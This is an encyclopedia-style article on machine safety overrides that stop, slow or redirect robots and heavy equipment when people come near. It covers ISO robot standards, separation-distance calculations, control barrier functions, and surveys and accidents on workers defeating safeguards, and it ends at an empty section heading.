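# Safety overrides that stop or redirect a machine when a person comes near, and the debate over human control

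## What a proximity override is and why its cancellation is disputed

A proximity override automatically stops, slows or redirects a machine when a sensor detects a person within a set distance, even if this contradicts the machine's current instruction. For example, a worker might step in front of a wheel loader on a building site while the operator is driving it forward. The loader brakes to a standstill with the lever still pushed forward. The operator sees the worker, thinks there is plenty of room and wants to keep going, but the cab has no button to cancel the stop, so the loader stays where it is until the worker moves away.

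Engineers fit functions of this kind to factory robots, mining trucks, excavators, cars and driverless taxis, and aircraft have related protections that limit what a pilot's inputs can do. These systems vary widely in how much control they leave to the operator, meaning the person who gives the machine its instructions, whether on board, beside it or remotely. An override is non-cancellable when the operator has no permitted way to suspend it while its trigger condition holds. The worker in front of the loader is a bystander, a person near the machine who does not command it and has not accepted its risks. Few people would object to the loader braking for that worker, but people disagree about whether the operator should have a button to cancel the braking.

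### From the sensor to the restart

Safety engineers often divide a proximity override into detection, evaluation and reaction. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, describe one they built around a humanoid robot moving small cubes beside a conveyor. A light curtain, a row of beams across the open side of the cell, detects an intrusion. A fail-safe controller evaluates the signal and sends a stop demand by radio, and the robot halts. The robot also halts if it loses the radio signal.

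Evaluation can be as simple as detecting a broken light beam, or it can involve an estimate. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports a factory trial in which a neural network used 3D sensor data to estimate how much of the space around a workstation was occupied. Occupancy above 0.1% of a zone triggered a response. The zone should be at least as deep as the protective separation distance, which is the smallest gap between person and machine that still lets the machine stop before contact. It needs to be deeper when people walk faster or the machine brakes more slowly.

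The controller then blocks or replaces the operator's command before it reaches the motors. Software that does this by changing an unsafe command into the nearest safe one is called a safety filter. The machine then goes into its safe state, the condition it takes when its safety system takes over, such as standing still, lying down or backing away. For most factory machinery, the simplest safe state is having no power. But a walking robot without power falls over, possibly onto the person who triggered the stop. The robot in the cell that Ding and colleagues built therefore has to keep balancing during a stop, and it relies on software with no safety certificate to do so.

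Restarting is a separate step, and the rules for it vary. Engineers distinguish a protective stop, which a safety system starts automatically, from an emergency stop, which a person starts. After either one, the humanoid's cell stays locked until somebody clears the cause and acknowledges the stop at a panel. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), an international standard for safety-related control systems, uses the term "manual reset" for the function that restores the safeguard before a restart. The reset does not itself start the machine. Other designs resume without human action, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the specification for robots working alongside people permits this under defined conditions. The difference matters most after a false trigger, when the override activates though nobody is in danger. Automatic resumption may then limit the delay to a few seconds, while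 a manual reset requires someone to walk to the panel.

### Stop, slow or change course

The simplest override stops the machine. When the rear sensors on certain Liebherr wheel loaders detect a person, the drivetrain slows the machine to a standstill without the driver having to brake, according to ForConstructionPros' *Liebherr Adds New Wheel Loader Brake Assistant to Reduce Stopping Distance*.

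These overrides usually slow the machine before stopping it. The robot in the factory trial slowed to 70% of its normal speed when somebody entered a strip reaching 0.3 to 0.6 metres beyond the table, and stopped when they entered the workspace itself. This happened repeatedly because workers had to come close to load and unload parts. Excavators need more room. KHL's *The evolution of construction site safety* (2026), an article produced with help from the manufacturer Develon, describes a Develon system that slows the machine when a person is six metres away and blocks swinging and reversing at four metres. Trees, boulders and other machines appear on the operator's screen but do not trigger the stop.

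A machine can also change its target or path, as when a robot arm swings around a person or a vehicle steers away from one. This lets work continue, but nobody ordered the new movement, and a second bystander may not expect it.

A warning alone belongs in none of these groups because it leaves the operator's command in force, so there is no override to cancel. *Komatsu introduces human detection system on crawler excavators*, in Industrial Vehicle Technology International, describes a system offered on some Komatsu excavators that shows and sounds an alert in the cab when a person enters a risk zone.

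### The power to stop and the power to continue

An operator may have the power to stop a machine and, separately, the power to make it continue after the safety system has stopped it. Safety rules tend to grant the first power freely. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI systems, notes that any employee in California's refineries may recommend a shutdown over a process hazard, and the qualified operator in charge may order one. The technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes an enabling device for people who work close to a robot, a three-position switch that stops the robot if the person either lets go or clenches. Similarly, in a US proposal for cars without brake pedals, regulators expect passengers to have some way of directing the car to stop but would give them no driving controls, because passengers might misuse them, according to Jalopnik's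 *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes Will Turn Us All Into Nervous Passengers*.

The asymmetry is clearest in a design for a powered wheelchair that a remote helper can drive. Chandra, Thareja and George (2026), in *AVD*, rank its four sources of control from highest to lowest priority: an emergency-stop button, the on-board sensing layer, the occupant's joystick and the remote helper. When an obstacle comes within 50 centimetres in the direction of travel, the sensing layer may halt the chair, apply the brake and raise an alert, but it may never start the chair, resume its movement or steer it. The occupant can therefore overrule the helper but not the sensors, though on a plain reading of the trigger the occupant could still back away. Much of this exists only as a specification. Chandra and colleagues measured their sensors on a small-scale vehicle and have yet to validate the stopping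 behaviour on a real wheelchair, so the design illustrates a principle but offers no evidence that it prevents injuries.

The usual reason for the asymmetry is that a mistaken stop wastes time, whereas a mistaken start can crush somebody. That holds only where standing still is harmless, which is not the case for a loader on a level crossing. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous machines, applies the same risk principles to the decision to stop as to the decision to continue. It provides for a handover to a qualified human, with a controlled stop if nobody takes over in time.

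If an override cannot be cancelled, the operator can still stop the machine but cannot make it continue once the override triggers. Most of the disputes are about that restriction.

### Four degrees of operator authority

The most permissive overrides let the operator cancel them at will. Volvo's collision mitigation system for wheel loaders comes close to this. According to Construction Equipment Guide's *Volvo CE Introduces Collision Mitigation System for Jobsite Safety* (2023), it brakes for two or three seconds when the loader reverses towards an obstacle and alerts the operator to step in, and site crews can switch it off temporarily for particular conditions.

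A stricter arrangement lets the operator cancel the override and continue at once, but requires them to log a reason afterwards. Liebherr's loaders already send the position of every detection to a map that site managers use to reroute footpaths, and adding cancellations to a similar record would be a small change. The log cannot protect a worker once the operator has cancelled the override, but it may make operators more careful about cancelling and show managers where the override interferes with work.

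An even stricter design allows cancellation only through a second person or a special mode. Muting is the planned, temporary suspension of a protective function under defined conditions. (ISO's definition is narrower and covers only automatic suspension.) *Muting safe process output data (muting F-PO)*, a manual from the drive maker SEW-Eurodrive, gives an example of strict conditions. The suspension ends automatically after a preset time of between one and 60 minutes, or after five minutes if somebody activated it through the emergency mode. A separate safety input can still cut the motor's torque throughout, so the crew can continue for a limited time without losing the ability to stop.

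At the far end there is no cancellation at all, as with the wheelchair's sensing layer and the loader on the building site.

Crews can also defeat a safeguard, which means disabling or bypassing it in a way its designer did not intend, without meeting the manual's conditions for cancellation. Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV) surveyed 839 people, mostly safety professionals, about this between 2020 and 2022. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports their estimate that crews had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, and on 10% permanently. The survey recruited respondents partly through trade fairs and social media, and the estimates cover fences and doors as well as sensors. Of the respondents, 14.9% thought crews frequently or permanently defeated light barriers and similar protective devices, compared with 45.4% for movable guards. Respondents named troubleshooting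 most often as the occasion for defeating safeguards (63.3%). DGUV attributes this partly to manufacturers who supply no safe operating mode for such work, which supports providing a well-designed special mode rather than banning cancellation outright.

### Consent and error

The best argument for leaving out the cancel button is that it lets the operator finish sooner by putting a bystander at risk. A worker standing behind an excavator does not know that the driver has just pressed "continue", and has no time to agree or object. Operators may accept risks for themselves, but not for somebody else. The operator's choice is also not always free. Just over half of DGUV's respondents knew of a case where a superior was aware that somebody had defeated a safeguard, and DGUV observes that managers often put output first when it conflicts with safety.

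Operators also misjudge, most often when things go wrong quickly. In 2014 a release of toxic gas killed four workers at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas. *The Law of Stop* recounts that control room staff received several alarms and failed to interpret them properly. No proximity override was involved, but the case shows what can happen when protection depends on a person reading a signal correctly. Operators tire during ordinary shifts too. Develon's product manager, whose company sells excavators, told KHL that even the best operator cannot concentrate fully for eight hours a day, and that parts of the machine's right-hand side are out of sight.

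However, sensors measure distance and movement and miss most of what people know about each other. *Všechna nová auta musí nově hlídat chodce. Často zbytečně zašlápnou brzdu*, an article on the Czech motoring site Auto.cz, criticizes new cars that brake violently for a pedestrian who has already made eye contact with the driver and clearly means to wait. This evidence is anecdotal, but unnecessary braking does injure people. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* cites workplace injury filings in which a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo reported 11 injuries in 2025, largely from hard braking. One driver missed more than 150 days of work after an unexplained braking event.

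The objection is strongest where the stop itself keeps somebody in danger. The European Union's machinery rules require instructions for use to cover the "immediate and gentle rescue of persons". Somebody pinned under a machine is within the set distance, so an override without exceptions would block the movement that frees them, and the operator could not cancel it. The designer would have made that decision in advance, without seeing the situation. A researcher quoted in Tampere University's *Conceptual safety system could protect humans when working with automated machines* (2025) says that automation moves risk without removing it. Taking away a cancel button similarly moves the risk from the operator's judgement to the designer's.

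Some critics express this objection as a demand for meaningful human control, which means that humans, not only machines, determine what an autonomous system does and that humans are responsible for it. Philosophers disagree about what such control requires, and diplomats have adopted the phrase in talks on autonomous weapons.

### When a cancel button reduces harm

A small illustrative model, with invented numbers, shows what the disagreement turns on. Let p be the share of triggers that are real, so that 1 − p is the share of false ones. Let q_f be the chance that the operator cancels a false trigger, and q_t the chance that the operator cancels a real one. H_f is the harm of leaving a false stop in force and H_t the harm of cancelling a real one, in the same unit. Compared with having no button, a cancel button reduces expected harm when

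(1 − p) × q_f × H_f > p × q_t × H_t

Suppose that one trigger in ten is real (p = 0.1), that the operator cancels 90% of the false ones (q_f = 0.9), and that cancelling a real stop does a hundred times as much harm as leaving a false one in force (H_f = 1, H_t = 100). The left side is then 0.81. If the operator wrongly cancels 5% of real triggers, the right side is 0.5 and the button helps. At 10%, the right side is 1.0 and the button does harm. The two sides are equal at about 8%, so the button helps only if the operator is more than about eleven times as likely to cancel a false trigger as a real one.

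That standard is hard to meet because someone who has sat through nine false stops in a row is likely to press the button on the tenth without looking, so q_t tends to rise with q_f. Better sensors also weaken the case for the button. If half of all triggers are real, the break-even point falls from 8% to 0.9%, because there are fewer false stops to cancel and more real ones to cancel by mistake.

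H_f covers only the harm that cancelling can still prevent. It excludes the test drivers' whiplash, which happens while the car is braking, so cancelling afterwards cannot undo it. It includes harm to a trapped worker, and a few such cases could raise the average H_f enough to reverse the result.

The comparison also changes if crews disable the override. With q_t at 10%, the button adds 0.19 units of harm per trigger. Disabling the override adds a net 9.1 units per trigger, because ignoring real triggers adds 10 and ignoring false ones saves 0.9. If crews disable the override for a little over 2% of triggers because it has no button, and a button would have prevented all of that disabling, the non-cancellable design causes more harm. DGUV's 27.2% is a share of machines rather than triggers, so it cannot go straight into the formula, but it suggests that disabling could easily reach 2% of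 triggers.

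## Factory robots: the protective stop in robot safety standards

In a factory, engineers can calculate how close a person may come before a robot has to stop. The rules for doing so belong to ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 addresses the companies that build robots. Part 2 addresses integrators, the companies that combine a robot with its tool, conveyors and fences and install it at a customer's site. ISO issued new editions of both parts in 2025 to replace those of 2011. A company need not follow an ISO standard merely because it exists, but OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety* notes that employers typically write the US version into their contracts with integrators. (European machinery law, which has its own section below, adds legal duties.)

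For decades the usual protection was a fence. NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety, recommended barriers with interlocked gates, which stop the robot when somebody opens them, in its *Request for Assistance in Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (December 1984). As a backup it recommended motion sensors, light curtains or floor sensors inside the barrier. A fence is little use where a worker has to hand parts to the robot every minute. In 2016 ISO published a technical specification for such shared work, ISO/TS 15066, which has since been incorporated into the 2025 editions of the robot safety standard ISO 10218.

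Sources differ slightly on where the specification's content went. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, places it in Part 2, while the American National Standards Institute's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists requirements for robots intended for collaborative use among the changes to Part 1. Both accounts fit, since the content about the robot itself went into Part 1 and the content about the finished installation, including the distance a person has to keep, went into Part 2. ISO (2025) still describes the specification as a complement to Part 2. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, whose author writes as one of the people behind the revision, predicts that the specification will eventually become a standard of its own.

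IBF lists three ways for people and robots to work together under the new edition. With hand-guided control, a person leads the robot by hand. With power and force limiting, the robot may touch people as long as the pressure and force stay below set limits. Only the third, speed and separation monitoring, depends on keeping people at a distance, so it is the proximity override.

### Speed and separation monitoring

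A robot under speed and separation monitoring may keep moving near a person as long as the gap between them stays larger than the protective separation distance. If the gap becomes too small, the robot must make a protective stop. The controller can often avoid this by slowing the robot early, since a slower robot needs less room, or by routing it away from the person. Nobody at the cell can order the robot to continue while the gap is too small, but it may resume without anyone pressing a button once the gap is large enough again.

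How well this works depends on the sensor. A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam parallel to the floor, often at about shin height, and measures the distance to each object. Some 3D cameras and radar sensors cover a volume instead of a single plane. A light curtain detects only that something has interrupted its beams, and a pressure mat detects only that someone is standing on it. An integrator must therefore place a light curtain at a fixed distance that is safe for the robot's fastest movement, whereas a controller using a scanner can adjust the distance from moment to moment.

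The distance is a sum of six terms:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person walks from the moment of detection until the robot stands still.
- S_r is how far the robot travels during its reaction time, before it begins to brake.
- S_s is how far it travels while braking.
- C is how far a part of the body can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor responds. It is larger for a light curtain with widely spaced beams, because an arm gets further through them unnoticed.
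- Z_d is the uncertainty in the measured position of the person.
- Z_r is the uncertainty in the position of the robot.

Suppose a person walks straight towards a robot at 1.6 m/s, the speed designers are to assume under ISO/TS 15066 when the system does not measure the person's speed. The robot moves towards the person at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and then brakes at a constant rate to a stop in 0.3 s. The person walks for the whole 0.4 s, so S_h is 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m. The robot covers 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m before it brakes. Its average speed while braking is half its starting speed, so S_s is 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.15 m. The last three terms together add an illustrative 0.20 m.

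If the robot runs at half the speed and brakes equally hard, its stopping time also halves, to 0.15 s:

| Term | Robot at 1.0 m/s | Robot at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| S_h (person walking) | 0.64 m | 0.40 m |
| S_r (robot reacting) | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
| S_s (robot braking) | 0.15 m | 0.04 m |
| C + Z_d + Z_r | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| S | 1.09 m | 0.69 m |

The slower robot needs 0.40 m less room. Of that, 0.24 m comes from the person's term, because the robot stops sooner and the person has less time to walk. If the robot still took 0.3 s to stop from the lower speed, it would need about 0.97 m, which would remove most of the reduction.

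Each additional tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 m to the required distance at full speed, because both the person and the robot keep moving. An integrator who replaces a fast scanner with a camera system that takes longer to process each image must therefore enlarge the zone. If worn brakes lengthen the stopping time from 0.3 to 0.4 s, the required distance grows by 0.21 m, but the zone on the factory floor stays the same. OSHA therefore advises employers to keep checking stopping performance and safety distances after the installation has passed its first inspection.

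The 1.09 m distance is also enough only for someone who is walking. A person running at 3 m/s would need 1.65 m, and with only 1.09 m could collide with the robot while it was still moving. The standard allows this because people in factories rarely run towards robots. That is a reasonable assumption about trained workers in the industrial workplaces the standard covers, though it would be a poor one about children.

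### How reliable the stop has to be

Keeping a robot at the correct distance from people depends on a working control circuit. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, grades safety functions by performance level, from PL a (the weakest) to PL e. Each level corresponds to a range for the chance per hour of a dangerous failure, which is one that would leave the function unable to act when needed. For PL d, the chance is between one in ten million and one in a million per hour.

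A robot that runs 4,000 hours a year at the weak end of PL d would have one dangerous failure every 250 years on average. A plant with 500 such robots would average two a year. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because someone would have to come within reach of the robot before a test or the system's own checks found the fault.

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 normally required PL d and an architecture called Category 3, in which no single fault may remove the protection. Designers usually achieve this with two channels, either of which can stop the robot. If the contacts of one power switch weld together, the second switch still opens, and the controller detects the mismatch and blocks the next start. However, some faults may go undetected until a second one occurs, and a single cause such as overheating can disable both channels at once.

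The 2025 edition divides robots into two classes. According to IBF, Class 1 is for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard. These usually need only PL b, which at its weak end allows one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or 25 years at the same rate of use. Class 2 covers all other robots, presumably the great majority, and keeps the usual higher requirements. ANSI mentions a test method for measuring the maximum force of a Class 1 robot, so a manufacturer cannot claim Class 1 just because a robot looks harmless.

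A performance level gives little information about what the sensor can detect. A working scanner may miss a worker whose legs are behind a pallet, and a second channel doesn't help if it has the same view. This is a particular problem for systems that recognize people with a neural network, such as the occupancy estimate in the factory trial described earlier, because the network can miss someone even when no component has failed.

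### Reset and restart

After a protective stop, the standards let the operator decide when work begins again. Where they call for a manual reset, ISO 13849-1 requires it to be a deliberate action on a separate control and to work only if all the safeguards are functioning. The control must be outside the danger zone, where the person pressing it can see that nobody is inside.

The view matters because a light curtain cannot detect a person who has already walked through it, so the controller gets no signal that anyone is inside the cell. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes a death in Japan in which one worker started a welding robot while another was still within its reach. The robot pushed him into the fixture that held the workpieces. If a corner of the cell is out of sight, an integrator can add a scanner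 inside. For servicing, workers can use a procedure called lockout, in which they lock the power off so that a colleague at the panel cannot restore it.

Automatic resumption can be just as dangerous when the sensor covers only part of the space. OSHA describes a service worker who cleaned the reflector of a light beam while the robot was in automatic mode. Cleaning it restored the beam, so the controller resumed the programmed path and the robot struck him. Under speed and separation monitoring, a robot may restart itself because the system keeps measuring where the person is, but a single beam across an entrance shows only whether light is reaching the sensor.

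Reset therefore does not authorize the operator to move a robot while someone is beside it. The operator may restart the cell only when it is empty, and restarting it with someone inside is an operator error.

### Muting

Pallets leaving a robot cell on a conveyor pass through an opening protected by a light curtain, and each one would otherwise stop the robot. Integrators prevent this with muting, in which additional sensors recognize a pallet by its shape or timing and suspend the curtain while it passes. The pallet fills most of the opening, so a worker cannot easily slip in beside it. The curtain must reactivate immediately afterwards, and the suspension must not expose anyone to danger.

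Muting can also let a person work close to a moving robot. For example, when one robot serves two loading stations, the controller can suspend the light curtain at the near station while the robot works at the far one, so that a worker can load the next part. The arm is still moving a few metres away, and a separate safety function has to stop it if it turns back towards the worker.

In both arrangements the control system starts the suspension, and the operator cannot request one just to avoid an inconvenient stop. Some systems make a narrow exception for a pallet that gets stuck in the curtain. The operator can then drive it clear by holding down a spring-loaded button from a position with a view of the opening, and the movement stops when the operator lets go. This button is the closest thing to a cancel button among the controls around a robot cell.

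### Manual mode

Programming and troubleshooting often require a person to stand next to the robot while it moves, as when a welder has to see the tip of the torch to correct a weld path. For this work the standards provide a reduced-speed manual mode, in which no part of the robot may exceed 250 mm/s. This person carries a portable control unit called a teach pendant, and OSHA's guidance is that they must have control of both the robot and the equipment around it. While they are there, nobody should be able to start the robot from the outside panel. OSHA also warns that some of the safeguards of automatic mode may be inactive during this work.

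The pendant's three-position enabling switch takes their place. It stops the robot when the person lets go or squeezes hard. Holding the switch in the middle position only permits movement, and the person must also press a key for the movement they want. After a hard squeeze, the person must release the switch fully before the middle position permits movement again. If several people enter, each with a switch, the robot moves only while all of them hold theirs in the middle position, so any one of them can stop it.

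This mode lets a robot move under an operator's command with a person within reach, and it is where the standards rely most on human reactions. At 250 mm/s, a robot travels 12.5 cm in the half-second someone might need to notice a wrong movement and let go, and then it still has to brake. That can be enough to trap a hand against a fixture. OSHA notes a common confusion in which a worker commands the robot to move left and it moves right from where the worker is standing. Its manual also describes an accident in which a robot moved unexpectedly during programming, and it lists the lack of a pendant with an enabling device as one possible cause.

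Older accident figures show why repair, programming and setup needed separate rules. Sanderson and colleagues cite a Swedish series of 36 robot injuries, 15 of which happened during these tasks and 14 during normal operation. Setting up a robot takes far fewer hours than running it, so the risk per hour was probably much higher. In *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots*, a 1987 Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, a Japanese official attributed six of ten robot deaths in nine years to unexpected movements.

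The exception is easier to justify than a cancel button because the person giving the command is usually the one at risk. The standards require everyone else to leave the cell or have a switch too.

### Workers who went round the fence

In July 1981 a robot killed Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Japan. The most reliable early description is in Sanderson and colleagues' review of four Japanese deaths. It does not name Urada, but it describes a matching case in which a repairman climbed over a safety fence while the robot was operational and the robot pushed him into a grinding machine. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* adds that unhooking the fence would have cut the robot's power, which stayed on because Urada climbed over instead.

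Later accounts disagree about the rest. According to Hackaday, he accidentally activated the robot while it was in manual mode. An article in *The Economist*, quoted in Slashdot's *The Question of Robot Safety*, says that he was in a hurry and failed to switch the robot off properly. The article also wrongly calls him the first recorded victim of a robot. Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* identifies the first as Robert Williams, whom a parts-retrieval robot killed at a Ford plant in Michigan.

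None of these accounts establishes why Urada climbed the fence. He may have wanted to watch the robot running or save time, or he may have thought it was already off. His death is therefore weak evidence that obstructive stops lead people to bypass them, although writers often use it that way. It is better evidence of the interlock's limits. The switch registered only whether the fence was open, so it could not detect a man who climbed over. A scanner or pressure mat inside the fence might have detected him.

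Sanderson and colleagues investigated a similar death in the United States at first hand. In July 1984 a die-casting operator with 15 years' experience entered the area around a working robot, probably to blow scrap metal off the floor with an air hose. The back end of the robot pinned him against a steel pole, which the company had installed as a safety device to stop the arm if it swung out of control. He had finished the manufacturer's training course three weeks earlier, and co-workers had warned him against going in. The investigators concluded that his own behaviour may have been the major factor. Their description of the site suggests that its layout also contributed. There was an open gap 32 inches (81 cm) wide beside the interlocked gate, and another of 19 inches at the other end of the rail.

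The rescue is relevant to the objection that a stop people can't cancel can keep a trapped person trapped. The robot stalled against the man's chest and kept pressing. Co-workers tried to move it away with the teach pendant and failed, and the director of manufacturing freed him only after somebody fetched a second pendant from another robot. The man died five days later. A stop alone would have ended the pressure from the motors, but he might still have been pinned. This is why ISO 10218-1 requires robots to have a way to move the joints without drive power in an emergency, for instance by releasing the brakes. Rescuers can then push the arm aside while the motors stay off.

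All five victims, four in Japan and one in the United States, were experienced, and all went in to fix something they saw as a problem. Sanderson and colleagues call the similarities striking but acknowledge that five cases is a small number.

### How often crews defeat safeguards

The best-known figure on bypassed protective devices comes from *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a report for Germany's industrial accident insurers. It put the share of protective devices defeated in metalworking at just under 37%, counting temporary and permanent cases. Writers have since repeated the figure as a measurement. *Machine safety* (2012), by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standardization, said the study "has shown" it, and a later DGUV report used similar language.

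The figure was an estimate, since nobody counted the devices in the factories. Apfeld and colleagues averaged the opinions given in 940 questionnaires, about 65% of them from labour inspectors and safety specialists and the rest from other people attending training courses. The safety specialists, who worked in the factories concerned, put the share lower, at just under a third, which is still a large number of devices.

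In a second part of the study, inspectors filled in detailed questionnaires on 202 machines where they had found a defeated safeguard or been told of one. This sample cannot show how common defeating is, because it includes only machines with a known or reported bypass, and it probably contains too many of the bypasses that are easy to see. It is much more informative about causes. On roughly 30 to 40% of the machines where crews had defeated protection for automatic operation or for setting up, the job could not be done safely without defeating it. About a quarter of the operators who named a benefit mentioned faster work and higher output, and many others wanted to see what the tool was doing.

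Bypassing a safeguard took 12 minutes on average. In 69% of cases where crews had defeated a safeguard for a particular task, they left it defeated during automatic operation, when the machine runs at full speed. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's service staff had shown crews how to bypass the safeguard.

On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), inspectors and safety specialists rated the added hazard at 4.23 on average, while operators rated it at 2.53. Apfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to habit, since somebody who has reached past an open guard a thousand times without injury comes to regard doing so as safe. There had been 27 accidents and 13 near misses on the 202 machines, though according to the report, defeating was not necessarily the only cause.

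DGUV's survey of 2020 to 2022 produced a lower estimate, that defeating affected 27.2% of machines across many industries, but this isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure, which is a share of devices in metalworking. For woodworking and metalworking alone, the later respondents estimated 39.6% of machines. Most respondents (57.3%) believed that defeating had become less common over the previous decade, though this, like the estimates, is an impression. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) linked the survey to about 10,000 injuries a year, but DGUV asked only whether an accident had ever happened as a result of defeating, so the answers cannot produce an annual total.

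In both surveys, crews defeated light curtains and similar devices less often than movable guards, which is encouraging for proximity overrides. DGUV attributes this to such devices getting in the way less. A worker can see through a light curtain and reach through it without opening anything. The difference may also be partly because a door switch is simpler to bridge.

### Removing the reason to defeat a guard

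Designers first responded by making switches harder to defeat. The European standard EN 1088 required that nobody could defeat an interlock in a simple way, by hand or with a readily available object. Apfeld and colleagues list such objects, including screws, needles, pieces of sheet metal, keys and coins. This makes improvised bypassing harder, but the worker's view is still blocked and the job is still interrupted.

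ISO 14119, which replaced EN 1088 in 2013, also requires designers to consider why people might defeat a guard. The designer goes through the tasks people will perform on the machine, including setting up, cleaning and clearing jams, and checks whether they can do each one with the guard in use. The designer then asks what they would gain by defeating it, such as time, a better view or fewer interruptions. DGUV publishes an assessment matrix for this purpose. If the incentive is strong, the designer should remove it before turning to hardware that is harder to defeat. A window or a camera may be enough if workers want to watch the process. If they need the door open while the machine moves, the designer can provide a special operating mode with low speed and an enabling switch, much like a robot's manual mode.

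If there is still an incentive to bypass the switch, the standard calls for making that harder. The manufacturer can mount the switch out of reach, fasten it with screws that cannot be removed, or use a coded actuator so that an ordinary spare will not work. The controller can also check that the switch changes state when it should. If the switch shows the door closed for a whole shift of loading parts, it may have been bypassed.

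There is good reason to address the incentive to defeat safeguards first. A British study of computer-controlled machine tools reached much the same conclusion as the German one. *Why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks* reports that the Health and Safety Laboratory identified poor machine design as a major influence, and that operators often found the guards impractical. One German survey came before ISO 14119 and the other after, but their figures are not comparable, so they cannot show whether the standard has worked. Design is not the only influence. In companies where superiors tolerated defeating, DGUV's respondents estimated that it affected 33% of machines, against 22.9% elsewhere, and 36.8% reported an accident from it, against 17.9%. Lax management may cause the defeating, or awkward machines may cause both the defeating and the tolerance. A new operating mode would help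 mainly in the second case.

ISO 14119 applies to interlocked guards and not to scanners or light curtains, but an integrator can apply the same reasoning to a proximity override. In the worked example, a colleague who regularly walks past at a distance of 0.9 m would stop the robot every time if it runs at 1.0 m/s, but never if it runs at 0.5 m/s. If the colleague passes often enough, the slower robot may finish more parts in a shift, and nobody has a reason to tape over the scanner.

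## Robots that change course or posture instead of stopping

A robot that stops for everyone who walks past may spend much of a shift standing still. If the robot is allowed to leave its path instead, the override has to choose a new movement as well as block the old one. Engineers often do this with a safety filter, which takes the commanded velocity (speed and direction) and outputs the closest velocity that satisfies a safety condition. If the command already satisfies the condition, the filter doesn't change it.

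The operator loses less authority than with a stop, because the robot still follows whatever part of the command is safe.

### The barrier condition

Many filters express the condition through a control barrier function. This is a number, h, that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. To keep a robot away from a person, h can be the distance between them minus a minimum distance. Many times a second, the filter chooses the velocity u nearest to the command such that

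dh/dt ≥ −a × h

The left side is the rate at which h changes, so it is negative while the gap is closing. The constant a sets how quickly the robot may use up the remaining margin. The robot may approach fast when it is far from the person and h is large, but it may not shrink the gap at the limit, where h is zero. A robot that always approaches as fast as the condition allows gets ever closer to the limit without reaching it, because h decays exponentially. If a disturbance pushes h below zero, the condition requires the gap to grow.

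Suppose the minimum distance is 1.0 m and a is 1 per second. This example ignores reaction and braking times, which the protective separation distance for factory robots takes into account. An operator commands the robot to drive at 1.5 m/s straight at a person who is standing still. The filter does nothing until the distance is 2.5 m. At 2.0 m it cuts the speed to 1.0 m/s, and at 1.2 m to 0.2 m/s. The robot then creeps towards the 1.0 m limit while the operator is still commanding 1.5 m/s.

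| Distance | Person standing still | Person walking towards the robot at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | approach at up to 1.5 m/s | approach at up to 1.0 m/s |
| 2.0 m | approach at up to 1.0 m/s | approach at up to 0.5 m/s |
| 1.5 m | approach at up to 0.5 m/s | no approach |
| 1.2 m | approach at up to 0.2 m/s | back away at 0.3 m/s or more |
| 1.0 m | no approach | back away at 0.5 m/s or more |

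If the operator commands the same speed at 45 degrees to the line between robot and person, the velocity has two parts, 1.06 m/s towards the person and 1.06 m/s sideways. At 1.2 m from a standing person, the filter cuts the approach to 0.2 m/s and keeps the sideways part. The robot then moves at about 79 degrees to the line, so its path bends around the person. A command aimed exactly at the person has no sideways part, so this filter would never steer the robot around them, and the operator or the planning software has to choose a side.

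When a person is 1.2 m from the robot, the gap between them may shrink at no more than 0.2 m/s. If the person walks towards the robot at 0.5 m/s, the robot must therefore back away at 0.3 m/s, although nobody ordered it to. If the person walked at 1.6 m/s, the speed that designers assume in factories, the robot would have to retreat at 1.4 m/s, possibly towards someone behind it.

Sometimes no velocity is safe enough. If two people approach the robot from opposite sides, each 1.2 m away and moving at 0.5 m/s, it would have to back away from both at once. The designer therefore has to provide a fallback. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, make their robot arm brake as hard as it can. The learned filter for humanoid robots in *FAITH* (2026) is instead designed to minimize the predicted peak harm. That may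 produce a better outcome than braking, but only if the designer's measure of harm is right for the situation.

The value of a also affects how much the operator notices the filter. In the example, the robot has to brake at 1.5 m/s² when the filter first takes effect. With a at 0.5 per second, it would have to brake only half as hard, but the filter would start to slow it at 4.0 m. A low value suits a robot with weak brakes but interferes with more of the operator's commands.

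### What the operator can still command

These filters normally have no cancel button, but some designs limit what they apply to. *Can I join you?* (2026) describes a filter for a group of robots, one of which a person drives remotely. The filter corrects only the autonomous robots, so the operator keeps full authority over the remotely driven one and the others have to get out of its way.

*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) addresses a different problem. A filter that treats every object as an obstacle would also keep the robot's hand away from the object it has to touch. The operator therefore selects a target, and the filter exempts only that object. This is close to muting and much narrower than a general cancel button. Near people, the system would also have to prevent the operator from selecting a person as the target.

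### A monitor that the planner cannot veto

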